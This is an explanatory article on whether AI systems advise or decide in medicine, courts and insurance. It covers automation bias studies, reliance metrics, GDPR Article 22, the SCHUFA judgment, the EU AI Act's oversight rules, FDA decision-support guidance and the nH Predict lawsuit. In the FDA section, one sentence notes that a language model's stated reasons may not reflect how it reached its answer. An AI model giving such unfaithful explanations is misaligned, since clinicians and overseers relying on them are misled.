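# AI as adviser, not arbiter: rules and evidence from medicine, courts, policing and the military

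## What does it mean for an AI system to advise rather than decide?

An AI system advises when a person can reject its output, and it decides when its output is final. Hospitals use both kinds. Software that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, computes a risk score from pulse, temperature and laboratory results and puts a warning on a nurse's screen. The nurse can examine the patient, conclude that nothing is wrong and dismiss the warning. An automated insulin pump, by contrast, takes a glucose reading from a sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose even while its wearer sleeps.

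Rules in medicine, courts, policing and the armed forces commonly require AI to work like the sepsis warning. The system may produce an advisory output (a score, match, ranking, draft or recommendation), but a person must make the decision. Software that works this way is called a decision-support system. An arbiter is a system whose output determines the decision, either because a rule gives it that power or because people let it. Software that is officially an adviser can therefore be an arbiter in practice.

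Lawmakers and professional bodies usually give three reasons for the rule that AI should only advise. A person may catch the machine's errors, particularly when the person has information the software lacks. A person can also be held accountable for the outcome in a way that software cannot. The third reason is legitimacy, because many people think a human should make the decision to jail, treat or kill someone, however accurate the machine is.

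### From offering options to acting alone

Many systems fall between the sepsis warning and the insulin pump. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, set out a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use. The right-hand column below adds the "loop" terms common in policy documents. "Human in the loop" means the system acts only after a person approves, and "human on the loop" means it acts unless a supervising person stops it.

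| Level | What the system does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Out of the loop |
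| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

The fit is rough because, at level 7, a supervisor who hears of an action at once may still be able to halt the rest of it, and some people would call that "on the loop".

"In the loop" also covers two different jobs. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a shorter scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995) that distinguishes them. Under "decision support", the system makes suggestions and the human decides and acts. Under "consensual AI", the system decides and acts, and the human only agrees. Either arrangement can satisfy a rule that requires a human in the loop, so the rule may guarantee only that someone clicks to approve the system's decision.

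A single number can mislead in another way, because it doesn't show which parts of the work the software does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The sepsis software does much of the analysis and none of the treatment. A nurse who sees the patient only through that analysis is free to disagree with it but has little basis for doing so.

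### Who signs and whose view prevails

All ten levels describe formal status: who has the power to approve, veto or act. They leave open how people use that power. Imagine two loan officers with the same software and the same authority to refuse its recommendation. One reads each file and forms a view. The other approves whatever is on the screen in four seconds. Both sign, and both are in the loop, but in the second office the software's view prevails every time. (Some legal rules try to catch this difference by asking whether the reviewer had the authority, information and time to reach a different result.)

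A statute or a screen design shows whether a system formally advises or decides. Its actual influence is harder to determine, because it depends on what the person would have done without the advice. Counting overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the recommendation, can't distinguish a careful officer with excellent software from one who habitually spends four seconds on each recommendation, because both would seldom override the software.

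### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite having access to information that contradicts it. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist.

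*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated recommendations. Taken literally, this definition excludes omission errors, where there is no recommendation to rely on. An experiment by Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows that these errors are too important to leave out. Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate.

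The students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and they followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other 12.

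Researchers disagree about why people follow a machine's wrong advice. Some say people trust the machine too much, and others say people use it to save effort, however much they trust it. The students in Skitka's study fit the second explanation better, because they followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they thought it less reliable than it was, estimating its reliability at about 82% when it was really 94%. Jovchevski and colleagues make a related distinction between weak automation bias, where people never look at the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias, where they see it and defer to the machine anyway. More time for checking might cure the weak form but would do little for the strong one.

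The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may avoid or overrule it afterwards, even when it plainly outperforms them, a finding Jovchevski and colleagues credit to Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes, including overconfidence and a general discomfort with automation. People may therefore accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject right advice (under-reliance), and a remedy for one can easily worsen the other.

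Heavy deference is not always a mistake. If a system is right 99% of the time, its user is right half the time, and its errors follow no pattern the user could spot, the user will do best by following it in every case. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) accepts this for random errors and reserves case-by-case judgment for systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise. This should satisfy someone who wants the advisory rule for the sake of accuracy, but not someone who wants it for the sake of accountability. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people in high-stakes work have a duty to exercise judgment, which they compromise by knowingly deferring to the machine.

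### How researchers measure deference

Psychologists studied how people take advice from other people long before AI became the adviser, and AI researchers borrowed their method, the judge-advisor experiment. A participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Schemmer and colleagues point out that without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the participant followed good advice or already had the same idea.

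For numerical answers the standard measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 160 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 30/60, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it does not measure the quality of the advice.

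For questions with fixed answers there are several options. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, set out the main ones together. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the system's answer. Neither depends on who was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a pair of measures that do:

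$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{person first wrong, AI right, person switched}}{\text{person first wrong, AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{person first right, AI wrong, person kept own answer}}{\text{person first right, AI wrong}}$$

A low score on the first measure means under-reliance, and a low score on the second means over-reliance. A perfect adviser-user pair would score 1 on both.

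An invented example shows why the pair is needed. Two reviewers each decide whether the same 200 insurance claims need investigating. Before seeing any advice, each reviewer is right on 140 claims, while the system is right on 160. Each reviewer and the system are both right on 115 claims and both wrong on 15. On 45 claims the reviewer is wrong and the system is right, and on the remaining 25 the reviewer is right and the system is wrong. Neither reviewer changes an answer that the system agrees with.

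| Invented figures | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Switched when the system was right | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Switched when the system was wrong | 15 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Agreement fraction | 175 of 200 (87.5%) | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |
| Switch fraction | 45 of 70 (64%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 67% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 100% |
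| Correct after advice | 155 of 200 | 185 of 200 |

Reviewer A's accuracy rises from 70% to 77.5%. A corrects 30 wrong answers but also changes 15 correct answers to wrong ones, and those 15 claimants are worse off because of the system. A also gets fewer cases right than the 160 the system would have got right by itself. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, so A's reliance is not appropriate by their definition.

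Reviewers A and B agree with the system equally often and switch answers equally often, but B is never misled. An auditor who saw only the 87.5% agreement rate could not tell them apart. In 130 of the 175 cases where each reviewer agreed with the system, the reviewer had already reached the same answer before seeing any advice.

Real participants can also behave quite differently from Reviewer A. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who got the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%, so under-reliance was the bigger problem on these measures. The test was slightly odd, though, because the researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, making its advice no more accurate than a coin toss.

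These measures are of limited use for studying real workplaces. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used novices, often on tasks outside their expertise, and 20 had participants answer before seeing the advice. Many workplaces show the advice from the start, so their records contain a recommendation and a final decision but no first answer. An analyst can use such records to compute agreement and overrides, but not relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

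Chatbots make the problem worse. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects the advice, and that a long answer may be partly right. A user can reject a chatbot's conclusion but still adopt its framing of the question, and a switch fraction would count this as independence.

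## When do legal rules treat a machine's advice as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved. France had already barred its courts in 1978 from judging anyone's behaviour by automated processing alone, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

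Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Having a person click "approve" does not take a decision outside it, according to 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities. The guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", as quoted in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo also reports that the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance requires a reviewer with real authority to overrule the software.

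The Dutch data protection authority's fine against Uber is the largest penalty so far under Article 22. Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If the regulators are right that no human intervened, the case gives little guidance on how much human review is enough.

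### The SCHUFA judgment

A harder case came to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) from Germany. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, referred to as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA compares a person with others who have similar characteristics to calculate the probability that the person will repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

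In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU tested the score against the three conditions in Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that the processing was automated. To assess the effect on OQ, the judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. They concluded that the score affected her significantly, and that producing it was itself an automated decision whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it.

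The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank might have to, but it couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA computes the score.

Under the judgment, calculating the score remains "solely" automated even if a bank employee signs the refusal, because the employee has no part in the calculation. The employee's behaviour still matters as evidence of how much the score affects the applicant. According to an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the bank's reliance on it. The same score might not be a decision if it were sold to a bank that often lends to low scorers. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

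SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, and the German court seriously doubted that German law provided one. The CJEU returned to trade secrets in February 2025, in case C-203/22. Rijo reports that the court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and must take any claim of secrecy to the regulator or court rather than use it to refuse an answer.

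The existing Article 22 applies for now, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The EU's data protection bodies wanted to keep the prohibition. An early compromise text among the member states dropped the proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the campaign group EDRi. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, White wrote in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

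### Britain's change of course

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision is now defined in the statute as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a token review is not enough to change its status. Organisations may let software make most significant decisions if they tell people about it, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

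A British company therefore has less reason than a German one to pretend that a human is deciding, but it still has some, because the safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out what it would count as meaningful in draft guidance published on 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

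- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the output;
- review at a point where this can still affect the result.

These criteria apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. In one ICO example that meets the criteria, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a personnel manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO also tells organisations to consider how far a decision depends on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, because reviewers find complex profiles hard to challenge.

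Under the draft, a "decision" includes a conclusion that may influence what someone else does. That seems wide enough to cover a credit score sent to a bank, although the SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts. The test for police and other law enforcement bodies is narrower in one respect, because section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018 refers to an "adverse" legal effect, whereas the general rule also covers favourable decisions.

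Compliance looks uneven. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports "inconsistent implementation" of meaningful human involvement. The regulator's study of recruitment found gaps among employers who said a person reviewed the results, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. The guidance may also change before it is final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Since May the regulator has had a legal duty to write a code of practice on the subject, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

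### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024 depend first on what a system is used for. If the use is "high-risk", Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Its assigned overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The sepsis warning from the previous section shows what each might involve.

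| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a nurse with a sepsis warning |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it performs worse on patients just out of surgery, and notice if warnings suddenly stop |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to accept the warning, or its absence, without checking |
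| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "70" means a 70% chance of sepsis or a rank among patients |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Dismiss the warning and examine the patient instead |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Switch it off without losing the patient's other monitoring |

Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do. It does not require a person to make each decision, and an overseer who always follows the output may be complying fully. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

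The item on automation bias asks for the least, and Skitka's experiment suggests that awareness alone may not be enough.

An Annex to the Act lists high-risk uses. In health care, they include triage of emergency patients and software that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for care. AI in medical devices can also be high-risk under the Act's rules for regulated products. In policing, the Annex covers tools that estimate the risk of offending or reoffending, assess the reliability of evidence or profile people during investigations. It also covers police use of remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match. For courts, it covers software that helps a judge research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

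Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category even though their use is on the list. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of four kinds of work: performing a narrow procedural task, improving something a person has already finished, detecting departures from past patterns of decisions without replacing human assessment, or preparing for an assessment. Software that translates documents for a benefits officer could qualify, but software that scores the applicant could not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider of personal scores therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling its product preparatory, much as SCHUFA could not avoid them by calling itself a supplier of information.

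None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that amendments postponing them were in force by late July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

### US agencies and the model developers' terms

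A 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, sets its strictest requirements for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary, quotes the definition, under which AI is high-impact only if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on matters such as civil rights, access to credit or housing, or health and safety. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Biden administration's earlier memorandum also used the phrase "principal basis".

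A system can fall under the rule even when a person makes the decision, because its output can still be a principal basis for that decision. Agencies must manage risks that include those from AI used to "inform, influence, decide, or execute" a decision, according to Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says*. OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* sets seven minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, training for the people who use the output, and human oversight in proportion to the risk. It requires an agency that cannot adequately reduce the risks to stop using the system.

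Companies that build AI models also set conditions by contract. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including credit, employment, housing, medicine, law enforcement and essential government services. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires review only where advice or decisions reach consumers directly, in fields such as law, health care, insurance and finance, but the reviewer must be a qualified professional in that field and must review the output before it is final. Neither policy specifies how thorough the review must be.

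### One score, followed 97% of the time

Imagine a public agency that decides who gets help with rent. A private company sends it a score for each applicant, calculated from payment records, with a recommendation to grant or refuse. A caseworker signs every decision. In one year the agency handles 1,000 applications. The company's software recommends refusing 100, and the caseworkers follow its recommendation in 970 of the 1,000 cases. To compare the tests, suppose the same agency could be in the EU, the UK or the US federal government.

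| Test | What it turns on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, for the agency | Whether caseworkers' review is meaningful | Unclear from the 97% alone |
| SCHUFA, for the scoring company | How strongly refusals depend on low scores | Depends on which 30 recommendations staff reject |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Meaningful involvement in each decision | Unclear from the 97% alone |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | The use, and whether the system profiles people | High-risk at any rate of agreement |
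| AI Act Article 14 | Whether staff are able to understand and reject the output | Could pass even at 100% agreement |
| M-25-21 | Whether the score is a principal basis for the decision | Very probably high-impact |
| OpenAI's terms, if its model makes the score | Whether a human reviews the decision | Probably allowed |
| Anthropic's terms, if its model makes the score | Whether a qualified professional reviews output that reaches consumers | Depends on whether the policy covers this use and on the caseworkers' qualifications |

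Whether the SCHUFA ruling applies depends partly on which way the 30 overrides went, since the agreement rate is 97% either way. If all 30 granted help to people whom the software would have refused, then 70 of the 100 low scores ended in refusal. That is well short of "almost all cases", though a court might still find that the decisions drew strongly on the score. If all 30 instead refused people with good scores, then every low score ended in refusal, and the company is in SCHUFA's position.

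To assess the agency's own position under EU or UK law, investigators would need to know how the caseworkers worked. If they read each file, could see the payment records and were free to disagree, all 1,000 decisions may have had meaningful involvement. If they saw only the score and had 20 seconds for each applicant, probably none did, including the 30 in which they overrode it. If the agency reviewed only the 100 proposed refusals, the 900 approvals would be solely automated decisions with a legal effect, because granting a benefit is a legal effect too.

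The consequences for a refused applicant also differ. In the EU, if the scoring company's output is a decision under Article 22, the applicant can demand an explanation from that company, and the scoring is unlawful unless an exception covers it. In the UK, if the agency's decision was solely automated, the applicant can contest the decision and have a person review it, but the automation is generally lawful. In the US, if the score is classified as high-impact, the agency must test and monitor it and provide human oversight, but can keep following it 97% of the time.

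## What do medical rules require of software that advises clinicians?

In the United States, medical software that only advises a clinician can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main federal statute on food, drugs and devices. Developers can sell qualifying software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they may need the agency's permission to sell software that doesn't qualify, which is regulated as a device.

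The software must meet four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January.

| Criterion | What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not acquire or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system | Software that measures a nodule on a scan |
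| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines | A risk score that uses genetic variants of no established relevance |
| 3 | Support or give recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment | A dose calculator for patients |
| 4 | Enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it | A sepsis alarm |

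The first two criteria concern data, so software that ranks possible diagnoses from a scan is a device even if the radiologist has plenty of time to consider the list. The last two concern the clinician's role. The sepsis alarm fails both because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision, so it isn't exempt even though a nurse is free to dismiss the warning.

### One recommendation or several

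Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software failed criterion 3 if it gave the user a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. The boundary fell roughly between levels 3 and 4 on the ten-level scale of automation. At level 3 the system narrows the options to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one.

The 2026 version is more tolerant of software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes this software as "non-device", which is slightly too generous. As *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out, the agency has only chosen not to regulate these products,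 and it can change its mind without changing the law.

It is also hard to tell when only one option is appropriate. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, yet doctors can often choose among several. A risk score offers no options. At a March 2026 town hall, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff used a looser phrase, "one clinically appropriate output", and confirmed that the policy covers a single risk score where giving only one is clinically appropriate. On that reading, the exception removes most of the old objection to single answers.

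The FDA made these changes without seeking public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if the developer has not validated them properly.

### How much time is enough?

The FDA illustrates its new tolerance with pairs of similar products. It would leave the first of each pair alone and regulate the second.

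| Left alone | Regulated | Criterion the second fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | 4 |
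| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image | 1 |

In the first pair, both products may give the same doctor the same kind of number. With the long-term score, the doctor can check the blood pressure reading, ask about smoking and look up the studies behind the estimate. The FDA presumes that a doctor warned about the next 24 hours won't have time to do that.

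According to Foley & Lardner's *Developers Take Note*, in 2022 the FDA discussed time pressure and automation bias, which it associated with single answers, under criterion 3. Both now come under criterion 4. Gonzalez and Newberger see no practical effect, since urgent software was already a device, but the FDA's reasoning has changed. It used to treat urgency itself as a sign that the software was directing the clinician. Its main concern about urgent software is now that the clinician can't check the advice.

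The FDA sets no fixed cut-off for how long a clinician needs, so a developer has to argue for one. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, said at the town hall that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still meet criterion 4. Use in intensive care doesn't automatically make software a device either.

Some lawyers think the time test should not exist. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that Brad Thompson, a regulatory attorney, objected in 2022 that Congress had not written the test into the statute. The FDA's best reply is that the statute requires independent review, which takes time. Cooley adds that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. That is weak support for a rule about hospitals, though it is plausible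 that hurried people check less.

The exemption makes most sense as a trade in which the FDA examines the software only if clinicians can't check its advice themselves. If a clinician could check the advice but doesn't, neither the clinician nor the FDA provides a safeguard.

### Similar advice, different status

To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that a developer tell clinicians:

- what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients;
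- which information it needs and of what quality;
- how the developer built and tested it, in plain language;
- which facts about the patient matter to the recommendation, and which are missing or doubtful.

Two of the agency's examples, neither involving an urgent decision, show how this information affects whether software is a device. In one, software searches a database of clinical studies and gives an oncologist a ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs, and in the other it does the same for depression treatments. The cancer software meets criterion 4 because the doctor gets the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the reasons for the ranking and the studies that best match the patient. The depression software is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches.

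A large amount of training data doesn't make up for poor disclosure. In another of the FDA's examples, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to recommend follow-up after a mammogram. The software still fails because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it considered, which variables drove the recommendation, or whether the developer tested it on separate data from a suitable mix of patients.

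The 2026 guidance gives developers more room than the 2022 version. They may summarise their general approach in as much detail as suits the user, and should put the most useful information first to avoid overloading the clinician. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to help companies with complex or secret algorithms. Deoras said that software built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, could also qualify if it sufficiently enabled independent review. A plausible written explanation may not be enough, since a model's stated reasons can have little to do with how it produced its answer.

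### Intended use and actual use

Under the statute, the exemption for the software in the chemotherapy example depends on whether the developer intends professionals to rely primarily on the recommendation, not on whether the oncologist opens the studies. The FDA looks for that intent in the software's design and labelling. If a cancer department spent a year prescribing every patient the first drug on the list, the software could remain exempt, although in practice it would have become the arbiter. The EU court in the SCHUFA case took the opposite approach and classified a credit score partly by what banks did with it.

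A reasonable defence of the American rule is that a developer controls what it discloses but not how a busy hospital uses the product. If legal status depended on use, the same software might be a device in one hospital and exempt in the next, and the developer would learn this only after selling it.

The rule still assumes that people will check a recommendation if they can. Skitka's students followed most of the monitoring aid's wrong instructions even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. The guidance mentions that some developers may need usability testing, but Deoras said the FDA has no specific recommendations on what such tests should show. The FDA may ask for evidence if it doubts that a product meets criterion 4. A test could show that doctors understand a recommendation without showing that they would reject a bad one, which is what trials with deliberately wrong advice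 measure.

### Generative AI and responsibility for errors

In a discussion paper on generative AI published on 18 August 2026, the FDA raised the problem that a chatbot can start by offering general information and end by telling someone to go to hospital. The paper sorts software functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also suggests that patients, and perhaps generalist doctors, may be less able than specialists to judge an output.

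None of this is policy yet. Comments closed on 19 October, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's discussion paper also does not settle which generative AI functions are devices.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals have told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). By contrast, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, places more responsibility on physicians. Its 2024 guidance, which does not bind individual boards, holds physicians responsible for their use of AI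 and expects them to be able to explain why they followed a recommendation or departed from it. This goes further than criterion 4, because a doctor who accepts good advice without thinking may still fall below the professional standard.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants physicians to keep making the decisions. In June 2026 it adopted policies calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage, as Physicians Practice (2026) reports. A separate resolution proposed to the AMA that year called for model legislation to stop medical boards from licensing AI "providers".

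In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that clinicians may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or hand difficult choices to a model. Along with advice on training and design, it recommended that independent auditors assess these systems after release and publish their findings. Auditors could detect clinicians' reliance on the software, which a review of labels would miss.

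### nH Predict and the end of coverage

Insurers use software to help decide what care to pay for, and the person reviewing its output may never meet the patient. The best-known dispute is over nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

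Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had let an algorithm, nH Predict, override physicians. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), by a critic of the insurance industry. UnitedHealth has maintained that nH Predict is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

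The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed. If the company denied care to 10,000 patients, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are also common among private Medicare plans. By Potter's figures, these plans turned down 3.2 million requests in 2023, and more than 80% of the appealed denials were overturned.

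A target in naviHealth's internal documents is more telling. Potter writes that in 2023 the company wanted rehabilitation stays to be within 1% of the days the algorithm had projected, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. An employee under such a target might be formally free to depart from the projection but would have a strong reason not to.

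The surviving claims depend on a promise in the insurance plan. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that UnitedHealthcare's documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court may therefore have to determine whether a physician who signs after the software makes its projection has made the decision. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven disputed categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August the parties were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence, and the case had not reached trial.

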